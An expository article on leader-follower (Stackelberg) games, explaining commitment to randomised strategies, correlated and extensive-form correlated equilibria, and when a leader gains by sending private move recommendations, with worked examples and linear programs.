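# Committing to a randomised plan through recommendations in sequential leader-follower games

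## Background: game trees, commitment and randomised strategies

In a leader-follower game, which economists also call a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) publicly commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees the commitment and then does whatever is best for him. The strategy can be random. For example, an inspector may commit to checking a gate on 40% of days without telling anyone which days. If the game has several steps, the leader can also use a lottery to draw a full plan of play, covering both her moves and the follower's. The follower knows the odds but doesn't see the draw. Each time he has to choose, the leader recommends the move that the draw assigns to him. Game theorists have studied this kind of commitment since about 2010, building on Robert Aumann's 1974 idea of correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator reveals the result of a lottery to the players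 only as private advice.

### The game tree

A sequential game can be drawn as a tree. Each node is a position, each branch out of it is a move, and play runs from the root to a leaf, where both players receive their payoffs. At some nodes a chance move, rather than a player, picks the branch, with fixed probabilities that both players know. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, uses Kuhn poker as an example. A dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King, so the tree starts with a chance move that has six branches, one per deal, each with probability 1/6. Player 1 then checks or bets a dollar, player 2 responds, and at most one more decision follows.

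A player who holds the Queen does not know whether the opponent holds the King or the Jack. Those two positions form an information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player must therefore choose in the same way at every position in the set. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, six for each player. If every information set contains a single position, as in chess, the game has perfect information. Information sets also let a tree represent simultaneous moves. One player moves first in the tree, but the other player's positions all lie in one information set, so the second player chooses without knowing the first player's move.

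Nearly all of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Farina states this as a condition on the tree that a player must have made the same moves to reach any two positions in the same information set. Otherwise the player could tell the positions apart by remembering their own moves.

### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure strategy specifies one move for every information set a player might reach, including those that the player's other choices rule out. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) gives a small example in which player 1 opens with X or Y, and player 2, who sees the opening, picks A or B after X and C or D after Y. Player 2 has four pure strategies: AC, AD, BC and BD. Each further information set multiplies the number of strategies, so a player with twenty two-way choices has more than a million.

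A player using a mixed strategy draws a complete plan, or pure strategy, at random before play and follows it. With a behavioural strategy, the player instead randomises independently at each information set reached during play. If player 2 chooses A with probability 0.6 after X and C with probability 0.5 after Y, multiplying the probabilities gives the equivalent mixed strategy: 0.3 on AC, 0.3 on AD, 0.2 on BC and 0.2 on BD. Conversely, the behavioural probability of a move is the total probability of the plans that contain both that move and the player's earlier moves leading up to it, divided by the total probability of the plans that contain those earlier moves.

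Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that under perfect recall this conversion always works, meaning that the two strategies reach every leaf with the same probability whatever the opponent does. Without perfect recall, it can fail. Suppose a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and then chooses left or right again. A mixed strategy can put half its weight on left-left and half on right-right, but independent coin tosses that sometimes give left-left and sometimes right-right will also sometimes give left-right. Kuhn also proved the converse, that the equivalence holds only in games with perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) observe in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that the major textbooks mostly omit the converse.

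The conversion loses any correlation between choices at different decision points. For example, a mixed strategy might play AC or BD with equal probability. Its behavioural equivalent chooses between A and B with equal probability after X, and independently between C and D with equal probability after Y. An opponent who sees only moves could never notice the difference, because each play of the game reaches only one of the two decision points, but one who learns part of the draw in some other way could notice and might act on it.

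### Commitment

A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all leaves of the game tree, of the player's payoff at each leaf times the probability of reaching it. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff given the other player's strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. When the leader commits to a strategy, the follower still plays a best response, but the leader's strategy need not be a best response to the follower's, because she can no longer change it.

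The model comes from a 1934 book by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, published in English in 2010 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. Two firms sell the same product, and one fixes its output before the other. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one can commit first, it does best to announce 6. The rival's best response is 3, so the price falls to 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. The announcement must be irrevocable because, once the rival has settled on 3, the leader would rather cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival who foresaw that would produce more than 3.

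The same advantage exists in games unrelated to markets. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, and Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, both work through the following common teaching example. The leader picks the row and the follower picks the column. Each cell gives her payoff, then his.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

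Without commitment the leader plays U, which gives her one unit more than D in either column. The follower knows this and plays L, so she gets 1. If she can commit to D, he prefers R and she gets 2. Merely announcing D would not work, because she would still want to switch to U afterwards and he would expect her to.

She can do better still by randomising. Let p be the probability she puts on U. The follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R, so he plays R whenever p is below one half. Her payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which is 2.49 at p = 0.49 and approaches 2.5 as p approaches one half. If p goes above one half, he switches to L and her payoff drops to p.

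The follower must see the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. If the leader tossed a fair coin in public and committed to whichever row came up, he would answer U with L and D with R, and she would average 1.5. No public lottery over rows can give her an average above 2, since each draw leaves her with one of the two pure commitments. She gains the extra half unit because the follower has to choose without knowing which row was drawn.

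### Ties

At exactly p = 0.5, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. The leader gets 2.5 if he picks R and 0.5 if he picks L. If he breaks the tie against her, she has no best commitment, because for every p below 0.5 there is a better one between it and 0.5. Her payoff can come as close as she likes to 2.5 without reaching it. *Computing a Pessimistic Stackelberg Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* addresses the same problem for followers who break ties against the leader, and its algorithm returns a strategy whose payoff is within a chosen margin of the unreachable bound.

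Most authors avoid the problem by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The resulting solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* (2021) adopts it. In the game above the assumption is nearly harmless, since the leader can make the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants by moving p slightly below one half.

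The tie-breaking assumption is less harmless when no small change in the leader's strategy would make the follower strictly prefer one column. If both columns gave him the same payoff in every row, he would be indifferent whatever she did, and her payoff would depend on which column he happened to choose. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) showed that the leader's possible payoffs form an interval in general, but are a single number in generic games, where the payoffs have no such coincidences.

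If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader. She can commit to her strategy from her preferred Nash equilibrium, and the follower's best response will leave her at least as well off as in that equilibrium. Committing to a pure strategy can leave her worse off. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who commits to rock loses because the follower responds with paper.

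### The follower's punishment value

In a game with several steps, the leader also commits to what she will do at positions she hopes never to reach. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a commitment to ways of responding to future events, which requires some means of carrying out threats. How much a threat can achieve depends on how far the leader can lower the follower's payoff. His punishment value at a position is the lowest payoff to which she can hold him from there on, when she ignores her own payoff and he replies as well as he can. Formally, it is the minimum over her strategies of the maximum payoff he can get over his.

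Suppose the follower moves first and goes left or right, and the leader then ends the game. If he goes left, she chooses between the payoffs (4, 0) and (0, 2), where her payoff is listed first. If he goes right, she chooses between (0, 1) and (1, 3). The punishment value is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. It is 1 at the follower's decision point because he can go right.

Without commitment, the game is solved from the leaves upwards. On the left the leader would take 4 and leave the follower 0, and on the right she would take 1 and leave him 3. He therefore goes right, and she gets 1. Suppose instead that she commits to tossing a fair coin between the two outcomes on the left, which gives her 2 and him 1 on average, and threatens to choose (0, 1) on the right. He gets 1 either way, and ties are broken in her favour, so he goes left and her payoff doubles to 2. Carrying out the threat would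 reduce her payoff by 1, but she never has to because he goes left. No threat could make him go left for less than 1, because he can guarantee himself 1 by going right.

When the players move simultaneously, the leader may need to randomise her punishment. In the two-by-two game, the follower can get the larger of p and 1 − p. The leader minimises this by setting p = 0.5, so his punishment value is 0.5. He also receives 0.5 under her best commitment, though in other games she may have to give him more than his punishment value.

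### Is a mixed commitment just a move in a larger game?

Commitment arguably needs no separate theory, because it can be modelled as a game tree in which the leader first chooses a commitment and the follower then replies. Solving this tree from the leaves upwards gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every position onwards, including positions that play never reaches. For pure commitments in the two-by-two game, the tree has two opening moves and the solution is D followed by R.

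Conitzer grants that the objection is formally right. For mixed commitments, the opening node needs one branch for every possible p, but the enlarged game still has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the leader commits to half-half and the follower replies with R. The follower must reply with R in equilibrium because, if he replied with L, the leader would have no best opening move. Conitzer's complaint is that looking at the problem only in this way loses something.

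The most concrete loss is computational, because nobody can write down a tree with infinitely many branches. Limiting the leader to a grid of probabilities does not help much. A leader with ten pure strategies who rounds her probabilities to the nearest hundredth has about 4.3 trillion mixtures to consider, and will probably still miss the exact optimum. Linear programming can find that optimum quickly, working directly from the payoff table.

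The enlarged tree also obscures how optimal commitment relates to Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed commitment is the same as the maximin strategy, which guarantees the leader the most against a hostile opponent. Nash equilibrium strategies are the same as well. Optimal commitment and Nash equilibrium therefore extend one idea in two different ways to games in which interests only partly conflict. Someone who thinks of optimal commitment only as an equilibrium of another game will miss that it is one of these extensions. The enlarged tree also makes it awkward to say that commitment never hurts the leader, because the claim then compares two games instead of two solutions of the same game.

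Conitzer's best precedent for treating mixed commitment as a solution concept in its own right is correlated equilibrium, which game theorists commonly treat that way even though it can be defined as a Nash equilibrium of a game enlarged with private signals. He concedes that the enlarged game tree for mixed commitment is still useful, and suspects that it offers the easiest justification for those who ask what rational players would have to believe. His case is therefore about convenience, which matters a great deal here because the choice of description determines whether anyone can compute the answer.

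One could treat recommendations the same way, by adding every possible message to the tree as a further move. Under an ordinary mixed commitment, the follower learns the leader's probabilities at the start, and after that only the moves he can see. If she can also tell him, at each of his decision points, which move her lottery has drawn for him, can she gain by it? And why would he follow advice that she designed for her own benefit?

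## 1974 to 2008: from advice before play to advice at each decision point

Game theorists first explained why players would follow advice by studying games without a leader. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, let players observe related random events before choosing, so that their moves could be correlated even though neither saw what the other did. Game theorists usually picture a mediator with no stake in the game, who draws a pair of moves from a lottery whose odds both players know and privately tells each player only their own move. The mediator can't enforce this advice. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by obeying whenever the other obeys.

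Aumann's own example gives each player three moves, but his lottery uses only two of them. Restricted to those two, the game is a version of Chicken:

| | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Hard** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. Two give 7 to one player and 2 to the other. In the third, both players choose Soft with probability 2/3 and average about 4.67. Suppose that the mediator draws Soft-Soft, Soft-Hard or Hard-Soft, each with probability 1/3. A player who hears Hard knows that the other has heard Soft, so obeying gives 7 and switching to Soft gives 6. A player who hears Soft thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either word, so obeying gives 4 on average and switching to Hard gives 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each averages 5. The advice has to be private, because if both players saw a Soft-Soft draw, each would want to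 switch to Hard.

In general, let p(a, c) be the probability that the lottery recommends a to a player and c to the opponent, and let u(a, c) be the player's payoff from that pair of moves. The obedience condition is that, for every recommendation a and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, c) · u(a, c) ≥ Σ p(a, c) · u(b, c),

where both sums run over the opponent's moves c. Dividing both sides by the total probability of a gives the player's expected payoffs after hearing a. The inequalities are linear in p, so linear programming can find the best lottery for any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. In Chicken, the lottery with the highest total puts 1/2 on Soft-Soft and 1/4 on each of the unequal pairs. It pays each player 5.25, and a player who hears Soft is exactly indifferent about obeying.

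A mediator who sends only recommendations can reproduce the outcome of any equilibrium that players reach using richer private signals. The mediator works out the move that each player would make after each signal and recommends that move directly. The players then know no more than before, so they have no new reason to deviate. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review of Aumann's article with the same title, *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, point out that Aumann's article does not contain this result. They also describe a laboratory experiment with the game of Chicken by Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in which subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from lotteries that satisfied the obedience condition and 53% of recommendations from lotteries that did not.

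### Advice during play

Aumann's definition also covers game trees, if the mediator draws a pure strategy for each player and tells them what it is before play starts. Game theorists call the result a normal-form correlated equilibrium. Its weakness is that players learn their later recommendations before their first move, and may refuse to follow the plan as a result.

Forges and Ray illustrate this with a game due to Roger Myerson. Player 1 chooses between "out", which ends the game with 3 for each player, and "in". After "in", both players move at the same time. They either coordinate on one of two outcomes, worth (7, 2) and (2, 7), or fail to coordinate and get nothing. If player 1 receives a full plan at the start, he will never obey one that leads to the outcome worth 2 to him, since "out" gives him 3. Player 2 therefore can't average more than 3. If the mediator instead waits until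 player 1 has entered, and then tosses a fair coin in front of both players to choose the outcome, entering gives each player an expected 4.5. Player 1 follows the recommendation even when the coin selects the outcome worth 2 to him, because he can no longer take the 3 and would get nothing if he failed to coordinate.

In 1986 Françoise Forges and Myerson each published a way for a mediator to act during play. Forges's mediator sends players private messages at every stage but receives no information from them. Myerson's mediator also asks players at each stage to report what they know, and bases its recommendations on their reports. Players then need a reason to report honestly as well as a reason to obey. In *Communication Equilibria in Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Forges (1988) classified both approaches by the number of stages at which the mediator accepts reports. She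 called the equilibrium with no reports an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, a name now used for a different concept.

### The extensive-form correlated equilibrium

*Computationally efficient coordination in game trees* (Forges and von Stengel, 2002) introduced the concept now called extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), and *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) developed it in full. Before play, the mediator draws a pure strategy for every player from a joint lottery with known odds. It is as if the mediator writes each recommended move on a card and seals it in an envelope marked with an information set. Players may open an envelope only on reaching its information set. Those who disobey get no more envelopes and must play the rest of the game without advice. The lottery is an EFCE if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

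*Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Ling and colleagues, 2019) states the test in terms of triggers. A player obeys until receiving a particular recommendation at a particular information set, which is the trigger, and from then on follows a plan of their own. A lottery is an EFCE exactly when no combination of trigger and plan gives a player a higher expected payoff than obeying throughout.

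Von Stengel and Forges illustrate the concept with a student who applies to work for a professor. A chance move makes the student good or bad with equal probability, and only he learns which. He then sends the letter X or Y, which costs him nothing and has no built-in meaning. The professor sees the letter and hires or refuses him. The student's payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Hire | Refuse |
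|---|---|---|
| **Good student** | 4, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Bad student** | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

If the student receives his whole plan before play, the professor never hires him. The plan specifies which letter to send if he is good and which to send if he is bad. Whatever he infers from it, he will want to send the letter more likely to get him a job, whether he is good or bad. Good and bad students therefore get hired equally often, and a hire is worth only 5 to the professor on average. She can get 6 by refusing everyone, so the payoffs are (0, 6).

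With sealed envelopes, the mediator can toss a fair coin to choose X or Y as a password. The good student's envelope contains the password, and the bad student's contains a letter chosen by a separate coin toss. In the professor's envelopes, the mediator advises her to hire a student who sends the password and refuse one who sends the other letter. A good student always sends the password and a bad student sends it half the time, so two thirds of those who send it are good. Hiring one of them is worth about 6.67 to the professor, which is more than the 6 she gets from refusing. Anyone who sends the other letter must be bad, so she refuses. The good student does best by obeying. The bad student's letter carries no information about the password, so either letter gives him an even chance of being hired and an expected payoff of 3. Averaged over the two types, the student gets 3.5 and the professor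 gets 6.5, and both gain from the advice.

This works only if a bad student can't open the good student's envelope. If the mediator had to ask the student for his type, as in Myerson's scheme, a bad student would claim to be good and learn the password. An EFCE therefore assumes there is some way to match each recommendation to what a player privately knows without relying on the player's report. Forges and Ray write that, to their knowledge, EFCE "still lacks firm foundations", but that recent computer science research has found it to have remarkable computational and learning properties.

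### Why chance moves make the problem hard

Von Stengel and Forges proved their main computational result for two-player games with perfect recall and no chance moves. In these games, a polynomial number of linear constraints describes the whole set of EFCE, meaning that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. The variables are probabilities for pairs of courses of action, one per player, and together they form a correlation plan. Some constraints keep these probabilities consistent with each other, and the rest are obedience conditions. Linear programming can therefore find the best EFCE for either player, or for the two together, in polynomial time.

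No such description exists for Aumann's original concept unless P = NP, meaning that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Few computer scientists expect that to be true. One source of difficulty is that a player could receive any of his many pure strategies at the start and might react differently to each. With envelopes, an obedient player has seen only the current recommendation and those for the moves he has already made. He remembers those moves anyway because he has perfect recall, so only the current recommendation is new to him.

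Aumann's version looks harder still with many players. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) proved that deciding whether a normal-form correlated equilibrium can reach a given payoff is PSPACE-hard when the number of players is unlimited. That makes it at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. In game trees, optimal equilibria of this kind are harder to compute than optimal Nash equilibria, although the reverse is true in payoff tables.

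The compact description fails even for EFCE when the game includes chance moves. Suppose a dealer gives each of two players a red or blue card at random. Each player sees only their own card and then plays 0 or 1. Four small tables, one for each deal, show how often each pair of moves occurs. In these tables, the players match whenever at least one card is red, playing 0-0 or 1-1 with equal probability, and always differ when both cards are blue. The tables look consistent, since each player plays 0 half the time with either card, but no lottery over plans can produce them. Matching whenever at least one card is red requires player 1's move with a red card to equal both of player 2's moves, and player 1's move with a blue card to equal player 2's move with a red one. All four moves would then be the same, so the players would also match when both cards are blue.

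Von Stengel and Forges showed that this can't happen in two-player games without chance moves, where every table that satisfies the consistency constraints comes from some lottery. With chance moves, a plan must work across many chance outcomes, and this can encode hard logical problems. Take a list of requirements such as "x is true or y is false". Chance picks one, player 1 sees it and names one of its variables, and player 2, who hears only the name, answers "true" or "false". Both get 1 if the answer satisfies the requirement and 0 otherwise. A plan for player 2 assigns true or false to every variable, so the players can be certain of getting 1 only if a single assignment satisfies the whole list. Because their interests are identical, they would obey the best lottery, so a fast method for finding the best EFCE would decide whether such an assignment exists, which is an NP-hard problem.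 If player 1 picked the requirement instead of chance, he could choose an easy one and the others would not matter.

Finding any one EFCE is easier. Farina, Ling and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method by Huang and von Stengel that allows chance moves and more than two players, but it is too slow in practice for all but extremely small games. Players can also approach the set of EFCEs by learning. In *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022), players repeat the game and track their regret, meaning how much more they could have earned in total by deviating at some trigger. After T rounds, a player can gain at most the largest regret divided by T from deviating from the average pattern of play. If regret grows more slowly than T, that gain shrinks towards zero. Neither approach lets a mediator choose which equilibrium results.

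### Deciding before hearing the advice

So far, players have heard a recommendation before deciding whether to obey it. A mediator can achieve more if they have to decide first. Forges and Ray take the following example from work by Hervé Moulin and colleagues in 1978:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

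The only correlated equilibrium is Top-Left, which pays each player 3. A lottery with equal weight on Top-Left, Middle-Centre and Bottom-Right would pay each player 4 on average, but a row player told to play Bottom would switch to Top and get 4 instead of 2. Suppose instead that players must accept or reject the lottery before hearing any recommendation, and that accepting binds them to follow it. If both accept, each expects 4, while a player who rejects it when the other accepts expects at most 8/3. Both therefore accept, and game theorists call such a lottery a coarse correlated equilibrium.

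Game trees allow an intermediate arrangement. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, defined the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), in which a player who reaches an information set must decide whether to accept the next recommendation before seeing it. They compare four concepts:

| Concept | What the mediator reveals | When the player decides |
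|---|---|---|
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium | The whole plan, before play | After hearing it |
| EFCE | One move at a time | After hearing each move |
| EFCCE | One move at a time | Before hearing each move |
| Normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium | The whole plan, before play | Before hearing it |

Each concept in the table allows every lottery that the one above it allows, and sometimes more, so the highest total payoff never falls from top to bottom. Players who know less when they decide have fewer profitable ways to deviate, though the coarse versions also require them to commit to following advice before they hear it.

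The concepts also differ in how much communication and computation they require. *Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) notes that EFCE requires more communication than either normal-form concept because recommendations are sent during play. In two-player games without chance moves, the best EFCCE can be computed with a smaller linear program than the best EFCE. For normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm's program ran two to four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

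### Battleship and Sheriff

Farina, Ling and colleagues built two test games to study the EFCEs with the highest total payoff. In both games, the mediator achieved significantly higher totals than Nash equilibrium, even though it could not enforce its recommendations.

The first is a version of Battleship in which players secretly place ships on their own grids and then take turns firing. The owner of a sunk ship can lose more than the attacker gains, so the players' total payoff is higher when fewer ships sink. The mediator recommends where to place the ships and then recommends some shots that are meant to miss. A player who fires somewhere else reveals the deviation, and the opponent's next envelope can then contain the location the mediator recommended for one of that player's ships. Placing the ship somewhere else is also risky, because a shot meant to miss may hit it.

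The other game is based on the board game *Sheriff of Nottingham*. *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (2023) summarises its rules. A smuggler chooses how many illegal items to load. He and a sheriff then bargain for several rounds. In each round he offers a bribe, and she accepts or declines. She then decides whether to inspect the cargo. If she finds illegal items, the smuggler pays her a fine for each one. If she finds nothing, she compensates him. Inspections only move money between the two players, while successful smuggling creates value, so their combined payoff is highest when a large cargo gets through. But the sheriff would rather inspect a large cargo than take a small bribe, and the smuggler is tempted to load more than she expects.

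The mediator can restrain the smuggler by using early bribes as a passcode. Suppose that each item is worth 5 to the smuggler and carries a fine of 1, that he can load up to ten, that bribes can be 0, 1 or 2, and that only the last offer can take effect. The mediator recommends that he load two items, make a randomly drawn series of early offers, and finally offer 2. It recommends that the sheriff accept if the early offers match the draw and inspect if they don't. She gets 2 either way from a cargo of two items, so she is willing to obey, and the smuggler earns 10 − 2 = 8.

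If he loads ten items instead, the advice stops and he has to guess the passcode. He gains 48 if he guesses correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. With one early offer, his chance of guessing correctly is one in three and he gains about 9.3 on average, so he cheats. With two, his chance is one in nine and he loses about 3.6 on average, so he obeys. Passcodes and punishments both rely on moves made after the disobedience, and Farina, Ling and colleagues point out that neither is available in a game without a sequence of moves.

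## 2004 to 2011: why recommendations add nothing in a one-shot game with one follower

The mediator in a correlated equilibrium has no stake in the game. In a recommendation plan, the leader takes over the mediator's job, chooses the lottery that suits her best and commits to playing her own part in it. When each player moves once and there is only one follower, this plan is worth exactly as much to her as an ordinary mixed commitment, even though it lets her do everything the ordinary commitment does and also talk to the follower. The short proof comes from the linear programs that compute the best commitment.

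### One program for each reply

The follower can always reply to a mixed commitment with a single move, and he breaks ties in the leader's favour. For each of the follower's moves, the leader can therefore find the best mixture that makes the follower willing to play it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006, and it also appears in von Stengel and Zamir's work.

Write x(a) for the probability that the leader plays a, u(a, c) for her payoff when the follower plays c, and v(a, c) for his. For a given reply c, the program is to maximise

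Σ x(a) · u(a, c)

subject to, for every alternative reply d,

Σ x(a) · v(a, c) ≥ Σ x(a) · v(a, d),

where the sums run over the leader's moves and the probabilities x(a) are non-negative and add up to 1. The leader solves one such program for each of the follower's moves and keeps the best answer. Some programs may have no solution, because no mixture makes that reply attractive, but at least one always does.

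Solving the two-by-two game from the background section takes two programs, one for L and one for R. If p is the probability of U, the program for L gives p = 1 and a leader payoff of 1, and the program for R gives p = 0.5 and a leader payoff of 2.5. The second solution is better for the leader and is the commitment found earlier.

At this solution the follower is indifferent, which is typical of mixed commitments. If he strictly preferred R, the leader could shift probability towards whichever row gives her a higher payoff against R, until he was about to switch or she was playing that row for certain. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved a general version in *Pure or Unstable*. For almost all payoffs, the best commitment is unique, and either it is pure and the follower has only one best reply, or it is mixed and he has another best reply that would leave the leader worse off. In the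 two-by-two game the other reply is L, which would lower her payoff by 2. Such losses are seldom tiny. If the leader's payoffs are random numbers between −W and W, the chance of a mixed optimum with a loss of at most Δ is no more than roughly proportional to Δ/W when W is large. She can still secure almost her full payoff by choosing probabilities slightly short of the tie, so that the follower strictly prefers the reply she wants.

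### One program for all replies

Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the separate programs into one. Its variables are probabilities p(a, c) for pairs of moves, one for each player. The program is to maximise

Σ p(a, c) · u(a, c)

over all pairs, subject to, for every c and every alternative d,

Σ p(a, c) · v(a, c) ≥ Σ p(a, c) · v(a, d),

where the sums in the second line run over the leader's moves a only. The probabilities are again non-negative and add up to 1.

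This is the problem of finding the best recommendation plan. The leader draws a pair (a, c) from the lottery, recommends c to the follower and plays action a herself. The second line is the follower's obedience condition, in the same form as in a correlated equilibrium. The leader has no such condition because she has committed to playing whatever she draws.

For a game with 50 moves per player, the merged program has 2,500 variables and 2,450 obedience conditions, while the older method solves 50 programs, each with 50 variables and 49 conditions. Conitzer and Korzhyk timed both methods on 50 games of this size from each of several standard families. The merged program was usually much faster, except on random zero-sum games. They suggest that a solver given the whole problem can quickly discard replies that are clearly bad for the leader. In preliminary tests on larger games, the older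 method was faster, perhaps because the merged program needs more memory.

### Why one recommendation is enough

The merged program allows the leader to recommend different moves on different draws. Conitzer and Korzhyk proved that she never needs to.

Suppose a plan sometimes recommends c and sometimes c′. Let t and t′ be the total probabilities of the two recommendations, and let V and V′ be the amounts they contribute to the leader's expected payoff. Her average payoff is V/t when she recommends c and V′/t′ when she recommends c′. We can label the recommendations so that V/t is at least V′/t′. We can then change the plan so that it never recommends c′, and multiply every probability p(a, c) by (t + t′)/t.

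- The probabilities still add up to 1, because c now has the total probability t + t′ that the two recommendations used to share.
- The follower still obeys. Each obedience condition for c has the same factor on both sides, so it holds as before. The conditions for c′ now read 0 ≥ 0, and the conditions for other recommendations have not changed.
- The leader does not lose. The two recommendations used to contribute V + V′, and c alone now contributes (t + t′) · V/t. This equals V + t′ · V/t, which is at least V + V′.

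Repeating the step removes one recommendation at a time until only one is left. A follower who always receives the same recommendation learns nothing from it, so the plan is an ordinary mixed commitment together with the follower's reply.

Here is a plan for the two-by-two game that uses both recommendations:

| | Recommend L | Recommend R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

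The follower obeys L, since 0.3 is more than the 0.1 he would get by switching, and he obeys R, since 0.4 is more than 0.2. (These figures are not divided by the probability of each recommendation, which does not affect the comparison.) The leader gets 0.3 from the first column and 0.2 · 3 + 0.4 · 2 = 1.4 from the second, for a total of 1.7. Her average payoff is 0.75 when she recommends L and about 2.33 when she recommends R. If she always recommends R and multiplies the second column by 5/3 so that its probabilities sum to 1, she plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3. He still obeys, and her payoff rises from 1.7 to about 2.33. She can then raise it to 2.5 by adjusting the mixture of U and D.

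After hearing a recommendation, the follower has a belief about how likely the leader is to play each action, and he replies to that belief. The leader could have received the same reply by openly committing to a mixture with those probabilities at the start. A plan with two recommendations is therefore a lottery over two ordinary commitments, and the leader's average payoff from the lottery can't exceed her payoff from the better commitment.

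The argument holds only if the leader can play any mixture and each recommendation has its own obedience conditions. Recommendations no longer have separate obedience conditions when the follower moves more than once.

### Commitment against correlated equilibrium

Adding obedience conditions for the leader to the merged program turns it into the program for the correlated equilibrium that gives her the highest payoff. Extra conditions cannot raise a maximum, so the best recommendation plan gives her at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium. The best ordinary mixed commitment does too, because one recommendation is enough.

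von Stengel and Zamir had already proved this theorem in 2004 by a different route. The journal version, von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, covers a wider class of games. Both versions compare whole sets of payoffs, so they do not depend on how the follower breaks ties.

Commitment can raise the leader's payoff by a lot. In the two-by-two game, U-L is the only correlated equilibrium, so commitment raises her payoff from 1 to 2.5. In Chicken, she can commit to Hard and get 7, which leaves the follower with only 2. The correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff gives each player 5.25, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that commitment benefits both players.

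Committing to a mixed strategy can also pay the leader less than a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players agree to follow a lottery's recommendations before hearing them. In the three-by-three game from the previous section, the only correlated equilibrium pays each player 3, and a coarse correlated equilibrium pays each player 4. If the row player leads, her best commitment is to play Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. The follower then expects 2.5 from either Left or Right and breaks the tie in her favour by choosing Right, which gives her 3.5. To get 4, she would need him to play Centre when she plays Middle. He would get 2 from Centre but 4 from switching to Left, so he would have to agree in advance to obey.

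### Two followers: the manager, the lion and the photographer

Recommendations start to matter as soon as there is a second follower, and Conitzer and Korzhyk give an example. The leader is the manager of a wildlife refuge, and the followers are a lion and a photographer. All three choose where to go at the same time. The manager can go to A or B, which are both out in the open. The lion can go to A or B or hide at C, and the photographer can go to A or B or stay at home, at D.

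- The manager gets 2 if she is in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is in the open somewhere else, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion gets 1 if no human is in the same place, and 0 otherwise.
- The photographer gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 for staying at home, and 0 for a wasted trip.

The manager's best plan is to toss a fair coin between A and B. She goes to the place that comes up, recommends the other one to the lion, and recommends that the photographer stay at home. The lion obeys because it gets 1, the most it can get. The photographer hears the same advice whichever way the coin falls, so to him or her the lion is equally likely to be at A or B. A trip to either place is worth 1 on average, the same as staying at home, so the photographer obeys. The manager gets 1.

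The manager can't do better. The lion can guarantee itself 1 by hiding, so it will only obey a plan that never puts it in the same place as a human. That rules out every outcome worth 2 to the manager. For her to get 1 every time, the lion must always be in the open. The photographer must then stay at home, since going out and never meeting the lion is worth 0. Only two outcomes remain, with the manager at A and the lion at B or the reverse. Each must have probability one half, or the photographer would go where the lion is more likely to be.

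An ordinary mixed commitment is worth half as much here. If the manager might be at either place, the lion risks meeting her anywhere in the open, so it hides and she gets 0. She has to commit to one place for certain, say B. The lion is then safe at A as long as the photographer stays away, but the photographer will go to A if the lion is there more than half the time. In the best equilibrium for the manager, the lion splits its time evenly between A and C and she gets 0.5. Without any commitment she gets 0. In a correlated equilibrium the lion again never meets a human, so a manager who expected it to be in the open would want to switch to the other place. The equilibrium therefore holds only if the lion always hides.

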